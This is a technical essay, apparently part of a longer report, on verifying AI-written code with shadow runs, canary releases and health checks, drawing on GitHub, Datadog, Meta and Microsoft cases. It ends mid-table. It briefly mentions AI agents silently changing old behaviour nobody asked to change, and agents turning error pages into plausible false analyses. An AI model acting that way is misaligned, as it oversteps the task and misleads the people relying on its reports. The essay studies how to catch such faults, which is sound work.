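Diffy compares whole services over a network. Scientist, a library for the programming language Ruby, compares two pieces of code inside the same running program. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) explains that the company built it while rewriting the code that decides who may access a repository. A developer marks the old code with `use` and the new code with `try`. For the shop's delivery fee, this could look as follows:

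```ruby
def delivery_fee(basket)
  science "delivery-fee" do |e|
    e.use { old_fee(basket) }
    e.try { new_fee(basket) }
  end
end
```

When a customer's request reaches this function, Scientist runs the old and new code in random order, measures how long each takes and compares the results. It always returns the old code's result. If the new code crashes, Scientist records the error without passing it on. If both versions fail with the same error, it counts this as a match.

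Developers can attach details to each comparison to help them investigate. GitHub shows a record in which the old access check returned false for a particular user and repository and the new one returned true, so the new code would have let that user copy a repository that the old code kept closed. This record is more useful than a count of mismatches because a developer can call the function again with the same user and repository.

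Scientist has no secondary copy to measure noise. Its manual, which the Linux distribution Debian includes with the software, suggests first running the old code in both places. Any mismatch in that trial has a cause other than the change, such as data changing between the two runs. This takes less computing than running Diffy's permanent third copy, but it measures the noise only beforehand, and there may be more at busier times.

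Sometimes developers can remove the source of noise. GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes an experiment with new code for merging changes. The old and new code ran one after the other, and the new code used the server's current time, so the timestamps often differed. GitHub then passed the same time to both versions, and these mismatches disappeared.

Running both versions in one program makes it harder to protect users from the new code. Users have to wait for both results, so if the old code takes 100 milliseconds and the new code takes 300, the function takes 400. Scientist can't stop new code that runs for too long. GitHub therefore began the merge experiment with 1% of requests and increased the share as it fixed problems. It also advises developers to run experiments only for as long as they need to gain confidence.

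The two versions may also share memory. If the shop's new function removed items from the basket while calculating the fee, the old function could receive a basket with items missing when it ran second. The manual shows how to give the new code a separate copy of the data.

GitHub uses Scientist only for operations that read data, because a candidate that writes to the same database or clears a shared cache could affect the real result. The manual adds that the new code doesn't run every time, so it may miss some writes. For a new storage system, the manual suggests writing all data to both the old and new systems and using Scientist to compare what they return when the data is read.

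The merge experiment shows that a "read-only" shadow run can allow some writes, as long as they can't reach users or influence the other version. GitHub's published code for the new version stores a commit, Git's record of a change, in the repository. But a commit has no visible effect until a branch, a named line of development, points to it, and this code doesn't move any branch.

### Which differences did the developers intend?

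Once the noise is gone, the remaining differences come from the change, and some may be intended. According to the description of a QCon conference talk about a comparison tool at Netflix, a refactoring should cause no functional difference, while a new feature should cause a specific kind of difference.

For a refactoring, developers can treat every remaining difference as a possible regression. GitHub usually finds a bug or missing behaviour in the new code, but sometimes the bug is in the old code or the data. For migrations, Adharapurapu's team is stricter and assumes that the old system's behaviour is always correct, including its bugs, because some customers will have come to depend on them. He would ask a customer to adapt only in extreme cases. Treating the old behaviour as correct seems a sensible starting point for AI-written refactorings too, since an agent that silently corrects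 an old bug has made a change nobody asked for.

When a change adds a feature, developers need to describe the expected differences in advance. Scientist lets them write rules for ignoring mismatches. In one example from its manual, a new permission system treats all staff as administrators, and a rule ignores every mismatch for a staff member. This rule filters out the expected differences but would also hide any unexpected ones among staff.

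Netflix instead transforms one of the replies to match the expected change. For instance, if a field changes from a list to a set of named values, the comparison program can convert one form into the other and check that the contents agree. This is safer because the comparison will still catch a wrong value in the new format.

The shop could do the same when it raises the threshold for free delivery from €50 to €60. For baskets between €50 and €60, it could take the current version's reply, replace a fee of zero with the standard fee, and compare the result with the candidate version's reply. If the candidate charged the standard fee on a €55 basket, the two would match, and any mismatch would raise an alarm. If the shop instead ignored every difference in that range, it would miss an error such as a €400 delivery fee.

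If the expected result is complicated, predicting it may take nearly as much code as the feature. Developers can then split the change, first rearranging the code without changing its behaviour and then adding the feature. The first part can be compared strictly, and people have far fewer differences to judge in the second. AI agents often mix the two kinds of change, as the shop's agent did when it reordered the checkout while speeding it up, so it may help to ask them to submit the parts separately.

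### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of requests. A single request misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the fault appears at least once is therefore:

P(at least one appearance) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a small p, this reaches 95% when n is about 3/p. If a fault affects 1 request in 100,000, the run needs about 300,000 requests, which takes five minutes at 1,000 copies a second. A small service would need much longer:

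| Fault affects | Requests for a 95% chance | Time at 1,000 copies a second | Time at 10 copies a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 hours 20 minutes | 35 days |

A shadow run that finds no differences can still miss a rare fault. If 300,000 requests produce no difference, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 request in 100,000 would show one. In a service that handles 1,000 requests a second, a fault just below that rate would still affect more than 800 requests a day after release.

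These figures assume that requests are independent and that the sample is representative of later use. Requests are often not independent, because the same customer sends many similar ones. Suppose each customer in the sample sends 30 requests, so the 300,000 requests come from only 10,000 customers. If a fault depends only on something about the customer, such as an unusual character in their name, and affects one customer in 100,000, the chance of seeing it is about 10%, not 95%.

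Five minutes of traffic on a Tuesday morning are unlikely to be representative either. Copying 1% of requests for a whole day collects about as many requests as copying all of them for 14 minutes, but the sample includes evening shoppers, nightly jobs and customers in other time zones. It also puts less load on the servers at any one moment.

The fault also has to be noticeable once it appears. In 300,000 requests, a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 will appear about three times. If noise causes a difference in 0.1% of requests, it will also produce about 300 false alarms, so only about 1% of the alarms will be real. Grouping similar differences helps if the three real ones resemble each other and not the noise. Otherwise someone has to check about a hundred differences to find each real one, and more traffic doesn't improve that ratio.

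### Datadog's shadowing platform

Datadog, the monitoring company, has built a platform that combines many of these elements. McGovern, Zvorygin and colleagues explain in *Three internal tools Datadog built with AI that improved developer experience* that customers can send the company data without first defining its structure, which makes changes to the systems that search the data hard to test. A change might affect whether a field can be empty, whether the system treats a value as text or a number, or the order of results. Tests with artificial data in Datadog's staging environment weren't reliable enough, and a mistake in one service could cause a regression in another that depends on it.

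Datadog's services call each other using gRPC, a system for sending requests between programs. When a service receives a request, the platform duplicates it and passes the copy to *handlers*, code that each team writes for its own part of the product. A handler can modify the copy to create one or more variants. For example, a team with a new feature might add the setting `enable_experimental_feature=true`. The platform runs each variant through production services with read-only access and compares the result with that of the original request. Engineers review any discrepancies on a central dashboard.

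In this example, the two sides of the comparison differ in only one setting, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the feature. The services that run the variant must already contain the new code, but customers' own requests don't activate it. The comparison wouldn't reveal a regression that affects requests with the setting switched off, because both sides would run the same altered code. To find one, a team would need to compare the candidate version with a version that doesn't contain the change.

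The variants also reach the other services that help answer a query, so a team can see how its change affects services that aren't directly connected to the platform. The read-only restriction has to apply to every service involved, since a write in a later one could do as much damage as a write in the first.

Before the platform existed, teams built their own validation tools. Now each team writes only a handler and can use testing features that others have added. Datadog's engineers built the platform with the AI coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. One agent drew up the plan, another carried it out, and the first reviewed the result. A bug in the comparison code could hide a bug in the change being tested. A team could test for this by creating a variant known to give a different answer and checking that the difference appears on the dashboard.

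The platform's query system handles hundreds of thousands of queries per second. At 100,000 comparisons a second, a fault affecting 1 query in 100,000 would have a 95% chance of appearing within three seconds, if queries were independent. McGovern and colleagues don't say how many of the queries the platform compares. They also don't explain how it handles noise. This must be difficult when the order of results could be wrong, because sorting the results before comparing them would hide such a fault.

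McGovern and colleagues write that shadowing gives engineers the confidence to deploy AI-assisted changes, but they don't say how many faults the platform has caught or how many discrepancies turned out to be harmless.

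## What have shadow runs been shown to catch?

Published accounts of shadow runs mostly describe individual faults. A few give counts, but only for patches from an older repair tool or upgrades for simulated robots. None of the work discussed here measures what share of the faults in changes written by today's AI coding agents shadow runs catch.

### An AI-written server beside Redis

The clearest example with AI-written code comes from Datadog. Keles and colleagues, who also describe Helix, had an agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.5) write redis-rust, a replacement for Redis. Many companies use Redis, an in-memory database, to store results they will soon need again. After a few hours of discussing the design, the agent had a server that compiled and passed its tests, but many details were still wrong. For instance, its error messages differed from Redis's in ways that looked reasonable.

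The team then added checks one at a time, each in response to something the previous ones had missed. The first compared the server's responses with those of a table of keys and values in memory. Every operation went to both. If a program stored the number 5 under the name "stock", both had to return 5 when it asked for "stock". The table made a good oracle because it was so simple. The check exposed basic mistakes but couldn't test behaviour that depends on timing.

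To test timing, the team ran simulations with injected faults, as it later did for Helix. It also wrote formal specifications and ran Redis's official compatibility tests for the commands the agent had implemented. Another test checked *linearizability*, which requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single moment between the request and the reply. For example, once a server has confirmed a write, no later read may return the old value.

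After all these checks, the team did a shadow run in Datadog's internal caching system, which runs clusters of Redis servers. They set up a redis-rust cluster that received the same workload as its Redis 8.4 counterpart. Latency was similar, but redis-rust used eight times as much memory, partly because it reserved 512 buffers of 8 KB each at startup, a setting that suited an artificial speed test. Once the agent had the measurements, it took only minutes to suggest and make three changes that cut memory use by 87%. That would bring it down to about the same level as Redis.

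Ordinary tests rarely look for this kind of fault, as the InfraDev study found for tests that agents wrote. A shadow run reveals such a problem without a special test, as long as someone compares the measurements. But a load test with artificial requests would probably also have revealed an eightfold difference, so the example is little evidence for the value of live requests.

The shadow cluster also ran in staging. Keles and colleagues call the workload real traffic, but they don't claim that it included customers' requests. For the shadow cluster, they report only latency and memory use, and give no count of replies compared or wrong answers found. The run exposed a performance problem, but it remains unclear whether it would have exposed a wrong reply.

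An agent can also introduce errors when it acts on measurements from a running system. The agent used data on processor use to find ways to make redis-rust faster, but its optimisations broke the single-server linearizability test. The team's procedure was to run the full set of tests after every optimisation and undo any that failed. In a shadow run that measured only speed, the same optimisations might have looked like improvements.

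Datadog had earlier used live traffic to verify code optimised by BitsEvolve, an AI system that made some important functions ten times as fast. Keles and colleagues report the successes but not how many proposed optimisations failed on live traffic, which would be better evidence of what such testing can catch.

### Wrong patches on copied requests

*Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (Durieux, Hamadi and Monperrus, 2016) describes Itzal, a system that predates AI coding agents. When a Java application crashes on a user's request, Itzal generates patches from fixed rules, such as leaving a function early if a value is missing. It keeps the patches that stop the crash and runs them on copies of later requests. It discards a patch if the patched version gives a different answer from the original on a request that the original handled successfully.

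To find out how well this works, the researchers planted 16 faults in three open-source shop applications by removing code that dealt with missing values. They took a random sample of 80 possible patches and examined them by hand, judging 23 to be correct and 57 wrong. They then ran every patch on simulated traffic, 124 requests for each shop, and compared it with the original in four ways. The patch-by-patch results give these totals:

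| What the comparison used | Patches flagged | Wrong patches among them | Share of the 57 wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status code (success or error) | 16 | 16 | 28% |
| Content of the reply | 42 | 39 | 68% |
| Methods the request executed | 39 | 38 | 67% |
| Smaller blocks of code it executed | 42 | 39 | 68% |

Checking only the status code missed most of the wrong patches, because most of them returned a wrong page without reporting an error. Teams that copy traffic to a candidate version and watch only for errors can miss such patches. Comparing the content of the replies had a recall of 68% and a precision of 93%.

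Durieux and colleagues decline to calculate precision and recall because they don't consider their own judgement of the patches a reliable enough oracle. Some of the counts in their paper are also inconsistent. The summary of results gives 52 patches flagged by content instead of 42, and the text gives 16 wrong patches that escaped all four comparisons, while the detailed results show 14. By either count, about a quarter of the wrong patches escaped.

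The paper attributes these misses to simulated traffic that never triggered the wrong behaviour. Real users would send more varied requests, so recall could be higher in practice. But most of the wrong patches were easy to catch. Of the 39 that the content comparison found, 35 changed the reply to more than a tenth of requests. A run of 124 requests has a 95% chance of exposing a fault only if the fault affects at least about 2.4% of requests, and many regressions affect a far smaller share.

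At least one of the comparisons also flagged six correct patches. In some cases a letter was missing at random places in the page, and in others parallel execution changed which parts of the code ran.

A patch can pass a shadow run without being shown to be correct, as happened with a real fault in Mayocat, one of the shops. Mayocat crashed when it calculated shipping costs and the price per item was missing. Itzal produced 321 patches, of which 120 stopped the crash. Testing those 120 on copied requests ruled out none of them, because the simulated traffic included no requests on which good and bad patches would behave differently.

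Developers can recognise such an empty result by counting how many requests execute the changed line. Durieux, Hamadi and Monperrus (2018), in *Production-Driven Patch Generation*, use this count to rank the surviving patches, on the grounds that a patch that has handled more requests is less likely to contain a regression. The same count would be useful for an AI-written change. If a million copied requests produce no differences but only three reached the new code, the developers have learned very little about it.

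### Upgrades for simulated robots

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a shadow run with the tests that come before it. The researchers prepared 42 upgrades, 18 sound and 24 deliberately faulty, to modules that control a simulated robot arm as it grasps, aligns and places objects. These were component upgrades, not code changes submitted for review. The researchers repeated the experiment with five seeds.

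Each upgrade first ran alone in a sandbox under controlled disturbances. In the shadow stage, the old and new versions of a module received the same inputs, but only the old one moved the arm. The system recorded differences in their outputs, the warnings they set off and how they carried out the task.

On average, the sandbox detected 48 problems per seed. Half were cases of policy drift, in which a module moves towards or beyond the limits set for it. The rest were stalled tasks and weakened recovery from failures. The shadow stage then found another 17 cases of policy drift per seed, along with 8 cases of retry instability, in which a module repeats its attempts too often. The sandbox had found no retry instability. Qin and colleagues report that the shadow stage made 40% of all detections, which would require about seven more than these 25, apparently stalled tasks.

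That is about 80 detections per seed from only 24 faulty upgrades, which means many upgrades must have set off several. The 40% can't be read as the share of faulty upgrades that only a shadow run would catch, although the abstract presents it as a share of regressions. The figures also don't show how many detections came from sound upgrades.

Another result in the paper comes closer to answering that question. The researchers calculated from their recorded data that, without the shadow stage, the whole process would have stopped 16 of the 24 faulty upgrades (66.7%) instead of 18 (75.0%). The shadow stage therefore caught about two more faulty upgrades per seed, which is useful but much less impressive than 40%.

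Even this result depends on the experiment's design. The "live" conditions in the shadow stage were simulated too, and the researchers chose both the faults and the conditions for each stage. Retry instability appeared only with the timing used in the shadow stage, so a sandbox with the same timing might also have exposed it.

### When noise defeats the comparison

Noise caused a few false alarms in Itzal's test, and it can also make a comparison useless. Tucek, Xiong and Zhou (2009), in *Efficient Online Validation with Delta Execution*, ran old and new versions of programs side by side for ten real patches. The comparison failed completely for three of the ten because random numbers, event timing and the order in which threads ran caused so many differences. Running both versions on the same computer could also make the live service up to 2.6 times slower.

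The researchers' solution, delta execution, uses the fact that most patches are small. In one of their examples, a fix for the archiving program tar puts a 100-line loop inside a check that a certain value exists. The value nearly always exists, so the old and new versions nearly always do the same thing. Delta execution therefore runs a single copy of the program until it reaches the changed code. It then splits the program in two, runs each version separately and merges them again, keeping a record of any data that differ. It splits the program again whenever the program uses those data.

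While the two versions run as one, a random number or a change in timing affects both equally, so it doesn't make them differ. Delta execution worked for the three patches on which the ordinary comparison had failed, and it was up to 128% faster.

However, the method doesn't suit every change. Tucek and colleagues examined 240 patches from four large server programs and judged 77% to be suitable, plus another 6% with some help from the compiler. The method couldn't handle patches that changed the layout of data in memory or affected hundreds of lines. AI agents that submit larger changes may hit this limit more often. The 77% is also an estimate of how many patches the method can handle, and doesn't measure how many bad patches it would catch.

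A later system, *Tachyon* (Maurer and Brumley, 2012), checks patches in a similar way without access to the source code. It runs the unpatched and patched versions of a program at the same time on Linux and checks that they behave consistently.

### Automatic index changes at Meta

Some changes should affect only speed. *AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2026) describes a program that automatically adds indexes to Meta's databases. The work is probably a few years older than that date, since its latest dated references are from January 2023. An index helps a database find entries without reading everything. It shouldn't change any answer, but the database has to update it with every write and sometimes chooses a slower way to run a query because the index exists.

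Meta tests new indexes with a system called MyShadow, which makes a temporary copy of the database, adds the indexes to the copy and replays production traffic on it. Yadav and colleagues write that MyShadow is important for catching serious slowdowns that only a production-like environment can reveal. They don't say how many it has caught or how many slowdowns appeared later.

They describe the whole process as guaranteeing that production queries don't get slower, but they also call a second safeguard indispensable. After an index goes live, another program looks for queries that start to use more processor time and marks the index for removal if it is responsible. This is needed partly because some queries, such as those for monthly reports, may not occur during the replay. Meta also splits large databases across many machines, and a slowdown on only a few of them is hard to find without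 testing them all.

### A false alarm on the first day

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, October 2026) describes a shadow phase for a monitor that checks the output of AI agents for internal errors that an agent has turned into plausible text. In one earlier incident, an agent received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis". Wu, an independent researcher, built the monitor with Claude, so at least part of the code is AI-written.

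The monitor had no older version to be compared with. It read the agents' real output, and its verdicts appeared in a separate part of a daily report, where they couldn't affect quality scores or trigger alerts. On the first production run, a rule against repeated filler text flagged star ratings, which about ten of the content sources repeat for good reason. The false alarm would have recurred daily. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm.

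The shadow run did catch the false alarm, but the clean days are weaker evidence. A false alarm that occurs on one day in 30 has a 41% chance of not appearing in 26 days. The monitor may also have been quiet because it misses too many failures. In a separate test, it recognised all six examples of known failures and raised no alarm on four sound texts, but it missed all four examples of new kinds of failure.

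Wu then put the monitor into live use, where its verdicts counted. It again raised no alarms in 12 recorded days. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so the monitor's precision in live use is undefined. Wu had set the rules for the analysis in advance and reports the result this way instead of claiming 100%.

The shadow phase also missed serious faults in the monitor. When the monitor went live, the program added the monitor's verdicts only after preparing the material for the quality scores, so the verdicts changed nothing. The shadow phase couldn't have revealed this, because the verdicts weren't supposed to affect the scores then. An adversarial audit of the code found the fault on the first live day. Such audits found five of the ten silent failures of the monitor that Wu lists.

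### Estimating recall from a migration

A company that migrates from an old system to a new one could estimate how many faults a shadow run misses. It would count the faults that replayed traffic exposes before the switch and those that customers or staff find afterwards. If the replay exposed 45 faults and people found another 5 later (the numbers are invented), its recall would be about 90%. The true figure would be lower if some faults were never found, or if earlier tests would have caught some of the 45 anyway. To estimate recall for AI-written code, the company would also have to record which faults came from code that an agent wrote.

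## Which faults does a shadow run miss?

Almost every shadow run misses some kinds of fault because it blocks writes, hides the new code's answers from customers and uses only the requests that happen to arrive. Copying more of the same requests doesn't help, so finding these faults takes other checks.

### Blocked writes and missing state

Suppose a customer of the online shop pays for an order, and the connection to the payment service drops before the confirmation arrives. The candidate version sends the payment again without checking whether the first one went through, so the customer pays twice. In a shadow run, a stub replaces the payment service and confirms every payment immediately, so the code that handles a lost confirmation never runs.

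A simulation could expose this fault by dropping the confirmation on purpose. This would mostly take people's time, because someone has to build a simulated payment service that fails in realistic ways and write down the rule that the shop charges for each order only once. Datadog's engineers consider writing such specifications harder than writing code, but one payment rule would take far less effort to specify than their message system, Helix.

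Other faults stay hidden because the current version makes a write that the candidate version leaves out. Suppose a shop lets each customer use a voucher once, but the candidate version no longer marks the voucher as used after an order. During the shadow run, the current version still marks it in the database that both versions read. If the customer tries the voucher again, both versions read the mark and reject the voucher, so their replies match on every request. After release, no code marks vouchers as used, and customers can use them repeatedly.

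The operator could find this fault by giving the candidate version its own database to keep what it writes. The operator would then have to pay for a second database and replay every type of request that changes the data, as Netflix advises. A cheaper option is a test that places two orders with the same voucher on a small test database. An adversarial reviewer could write this test in minutes, but only if its list of possible failures includes using a voucher twice.

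### Reactions to the new answer

In a shadow run, customers see only the current version's answers, so their next requests depend on those answers. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop has a pair of shoes in size 42. The current version replies that they are out of stock, and the customer leaves. The candidate version has a new feature that offers to order the shoes from another warehouse. Developers can compare the two replies, but the customer never sees the offer, so the shadow run won't reveal an error that occurs only when a customer accepts it.

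A shadow run misses how other programs react to the candidate version's answers, because they never receive them. Suppose the candidate uses a new error code when the warehouse system is busy, and the phone app retries immediately, up to five times, when it receives that code. In the shadow run, the error appears once in a log. After release, each error could cause up to five more requests to the warehouse system while it is already busy.

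A canary release would show both problems, since real customers and apps receive the new answers. It needs little extra computing because the canary servers handle requests that other servers would have handled. The main drawback is that customers are exposed to the faults. If the shop has 200,000 visitors a day, the canary serves 1% of them and a fault affects one in 20 of those, about 100 people a day will encounter it until someone stops the release.

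### Requests that nobody sends during the run

In much of Europe, the clocks go back from 3:00 to 2:00 on the last Sunday in October, so the hour from 2:00 repeats. A customer places an order at 2:50 and cancels it 20 minutes later, when the clock shows 2:10. If the candidate version compares local times, it rejects the cancellation for seeming to come before the order. A shadow run in June can't include this request, however many others it copies. The formula for how many requests are enough assumes that the fault is as likely to appear during the run as at any other time.

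The shop could replay requests recorded the previous October, but it would have to keep customers' data for eight months and set the test servers' clocks to the old date. An adversarial search is cheaper because an agent can set the clock to the changeover and try an order and a cancellation. Reported costs per change range from a fraction of a cent for Testora to about $25 for Anthropic's review product, and the time people spend on false alarms may well cost more.

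Some requests are missing from a shadow run because only an attacker would send them. Suppose customers can view an invoice at an address that ends in its number, such as `/invoices/1042`, and the candidate version no longer checks whom the invoice belongs to. Ordinary customers follow links to their own invoices, so both versions return the same page. Someone who changed the number in the candidate version would get another customer's name and address.

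An adversarial reviewer can log in as one invented customer and request another's invoice. The result is easy to judge, because the software should always refuse that request. But reviewers often overlook such access faults, and even the best agent in the security benchmark missed more than a fifth of the known vulnerabilities. A canary release is even less likely to catch them. An attacker may not try such a request for months, and when one does, the page loads normally, so error rates don't change.

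### Faults in both versions

A shadow run misses faults that the old and new code share. Suppose an AI agent rewrites a shop's pricing code and reproduces an existing mistake, adding the standard sales tax to children's books instead of the reduced rate. Both versions return the same price, so the comparison counts the rewrite as a success. A canary release has the same weakness when operators compare its servers with unchanged ones, since those charge the wrong tax too.

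To find the mistake, the shop needs an oracle that doesn't come from its own code, such as the official tax rates. A property-based test could then check the tax for every type of product. Naziri and colleagues' agent found its fault in the scheduling program cronie similarly, by comparing the program with its manual. Most of the work is writing the independent specification, or finding one and checking that it is up to date. Such a mistake isn't strictly a regression, and a team may prefer to correct it in a separate change.

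### Load and slow leaks

A shadow run at ordinary traffic can miss a fault that appears only under heavy load. Suppose a server has 100 connections to its database. To show a product page, the current version uses one connection for 20 milliseconds and the candidate version uses one for 50, which lowers the server's limit from 5,000 page views a second to 2,000. In a shadow run with 500 page views a second, the candidate returns every page correctly, and developers who compare only the replies won't notice the extra 30 milliseconds. If the candidate is released and a sale brings 3,000 page views a second, requests pile up and customers get errors.

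A load test would find the new limit by sending requests at a rising rate until the service slows down. Recorded traffic can supply the requests. The equipment is the expensive part, because the test servers should match those in production, and the databases and other services behind them must also handle the load.

Memory leaks depend more on time than on load. Suppose a program fails to free 200 bytes after each product search. At 1,000 searches a second, the leak grows by 720 MB an hour and fills 16 GB of spare memory in about 22 hours. A shadow run that copies every search for an hour could reveal the growth if someone checks memory use. If the run copied only 1% of searches, memory use would grow by about 7 MB in that hour, which is hard to tell from normal variation.

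A soak test, which is a load test that runs for a day or more, would show a memory leak clearly, but it occupies servers and holds up the release for that time. Frequent releases can also hide a leak, because each one restarts the program and empties its memory. The leak then appears when the team stops releasing for a while, such as over a holiday.

### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

A bug that depended on both load and hardware caused a worldwide outage of Microsoft 365 on 12 November 2026. Exchange Online, the service behind most companies' Outlook email, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Only account administrators can open Microsoft's preliminary report, but Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes from it. ASCII.jp's *マイクロソフト、Microsoft 365大規模障害の原因を公表 3つの問題が連鎖* (2026)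 reprints a shorter version that Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, posted on X.

The bug was in a fix that Microsoft began installing in July on its gateway servers, which receive connections for many Microsoft 365 services. It caused *lock contention*. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and if too many tasks are waiting for it, work stalls. Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks and saw no problems. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without affecting customers.

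Microsoft had run load tests, but with different traffic and mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. Day, in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage*, explains that the company usually tests weaker machines to see whether an update will overload the weakest part of its network. That is sensible for most faults, but this one was worse on newer machines, presumably because more cores run more tasks at once, so more tasks compete for the same lock.

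IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* summarises the final report of 20 November, which lists the conditions that exposed the bug. About 15 hours before the outage, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams traffic to switch automatically to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service while Microsoft installed a new version. (The preliminary report had blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day.) Then North American demand reached its daily peak.

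Losing 14% of capacity increases the load on each remaining server by about 16%, and Microsoft says this alone would not have caused the outage. But as servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others with the same bug, and those failed too. At the lowest point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. If all their traffic had stayed in the region, each remaining server would have had at least five times its normal load. Instead, some of it moved to other regions and spread the failure worldwide.

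A shadow run in July would probably have missed the bug. It would have copied the gateway's traffic then, which lacked the extra load from Teams, and the fix caused no trouble under that traffic even when it served real users. By November the fix was on every server, so a shadow run of any later change would have compared two versions that both contained the bug.

A load test might have caught the fault if it had combined the newest servers, the extra Teams traffic and reduced capacity. None of these conditions was far-fetched, and Microsoft describes the switch between gateways as part of normal operations. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A hypothetical system with four types of server, three ways of routing traffic and three levels of capacity would need 36 tests to cover every combination.

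The age of the bug also delayed the repair. Day reports that Microsoft first tried rolling back recent updates, which had no effect. In iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Lamanna explains that the company's usual tools couldn't quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. Engineers had to build an update that restored the old code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. Early in the recovery, servers that came back failed again under the waiting traffic.

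No set of tests covers every combination, so companies also need to limit how far a failure can spread. Microsoft had barriers between groups of gateway servers, but they failed because of a separate issue. It now plans smaller failure zones and separate sections of gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

Microsoft has ruled out AI tools as a cause, so the outage is an example of a dormant fault but not evidence of how often AI-written changes contain one.

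### Phased release and Meta's health checks

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta checks changes after the shadow run. Meta's Service Health Checker uses server measurements at each stage of a release to determine whether the change looks healthy. Every code or configuration change to Meta's production systems has to pass this check.

The first stage can be a pre-release tier, a group of servers that approximates production by using shadowed traffic. KL and colleagues consider it an easy place to find obvious defects. They acknowledge that it can't fully reproduce production's scale, its mix of hardware or the load on other services. Hardware and load were the factors that mattered at Microsoft. The tier also gets too little traffic for some measurements to be meaningful. Teams with simple services may skip it to save time.

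The change then goes to a few production machines or one small region, and later to more. After each expansion, the system waits for a set period and runs its health checks. Every service starts with default checks on processor use, memory, crashes and errors, and its owners can add others, such as the response times of the services it depends on. The staged release can reveal faults that the shadow run missed because it blocked a write or did not show its answers to customers.

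A check can require the error rate to stay below a fixed limit, such as 1%, or compare the changed machines with unchanged ones over the same period. Suppose errors normally rise from 0.4% of requests at noon to 0.8% in the evening. If a change doubles the noon rate to 0.8%, the rate is still below the fixed limit and within its normal daily range. But the rate on the unchanged machines is still 0.4% at noon, so the comparison reveals the fault.

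Very small canaries handle too few requests to support such a comparison. If 1 request in 1,000 normally fails and a change doubles that rate, a canary with 1,000 requests will have about two failures instead of one, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 requests, it will have about 200 instead of 100, which is almost certainly too large a difference to be chance. Meta therefore lets owners skip some checks in the smallest phases.

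Longer phases would catch more slow leaks but delay other releases. KL and colleagues note that some regressions appear only after hours of traffic, and that the system has limited time to reach a decision. The shop's leak takes 22 hours to fill the memory, so a one-hour phase would miss it unless a check looked for steady growth in memory use.

Comparison with unchanged machines also fails when the change harms those machines too. If the candidate version's slow queries overload a shared database, errors rise in both groups and the difference between them stays small. Meta partly addresses this by using past correlations to identify each service's critical dependencies. The Service Health Checker then runs those services' checks too, so a change can fail the checks because it damages a service its author doesn't know about.

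When a check fails, most of Meta's release systems automatically return the affected machines to the previous version. Others pause the release and alert an engineer. Rolling back is quick because it reverses only the part of the release in progress, but it can't take back an email the new code has already sent or fix data the code has already written.

False alarms were the main problem in running the checks. Each one paused or reversed a release and lengthened the queue, and engineers stopped investigating checks that were usually wrong. Meta began estimating every check's precision and recall from what happened after its results, for example whether developers released the same change again after a rollback. Owners could also test a new version of a check on 30 days of past measurements, including known incidents, before using it. Meta improved the default checks too, which mattered a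 lot because most owners never changed them.

Within a year, the false positive rate across the company fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was too low by 0.5%. KL and colleagues don't define the rate precisely, but because the engineers tested it on failures, it is probably the share of failed checks that were false alarms, which would mean precision rose from 87.9% to 97.3%. If the 0.5% means percentage points, it is only two or three of the 500 cases.

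A sample of failed checks excludes regressions that passed. Loosening the limits would also reduce false alarms, and KL and colleagues warn that a check loose enough never to fire catches nothing. They don't report overall recall. They write that the system prevents a significant number of serious incidents each year, but give neither that number nor a count of regressions caught in the pre-release tier, so it is unclear how much the shadowed traffic contributes. The results also don't distinguish AI-written changes from others.

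Phased release also depends on the software that carries it out. In September 2020, Microsoft meant to send an update for Azure Active Directory, its sign-in service, to a group of test machines without customer data. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that a bug in the release system sent the update to every group at once. The automatic rollback then failed because the release system's data was corrupt. Engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong, but they had to change the configuration by hand. They finished about two and a half hours after customers first reported that they couldn't sign in.

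## How far can the two checks together replace human review?

Datadog has tried doing without human approval for one narrow kind of change. In *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, Chen and Nalla describe a system that writes faster code for a running service, tests it and deploys it within minutes, with no person involved.

The service, Unicron, prepares figures for dashboards. A customer with 10,000 servers may want to see their average processor use over the past hour. Adding up millions of measurements whenever someone opens the dashboard would take too long, so Unicron keeps the totals up to date as the measurements arrive. One function decodes each message, checks which of the customer's queries it matches and groups the matching measurements. BitsEvolve, Datadog's AI optimiser, looks for a faster version of this function for each customer's queries.

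### Unicron's five stages

| Stage | What happens | What stops a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | The system writes the customer's identity and queries into the code as constants | Nothing |
| Evolution | A language model writes variants, building on earlier ones that did well | The code doesn't compile or isn't faster |
| Formal verification | Verus, a proof tool for the Rust language, checks the libraries that decode messages | A proof fails |
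| Shadow evaluation | The candidate processes production messages that BitsEvolve has not received | Its output differs from the current function's |
| Hot swap | The new function takes over with the next batch of messages, without a restart | The file is invalid or lacks the right signature |

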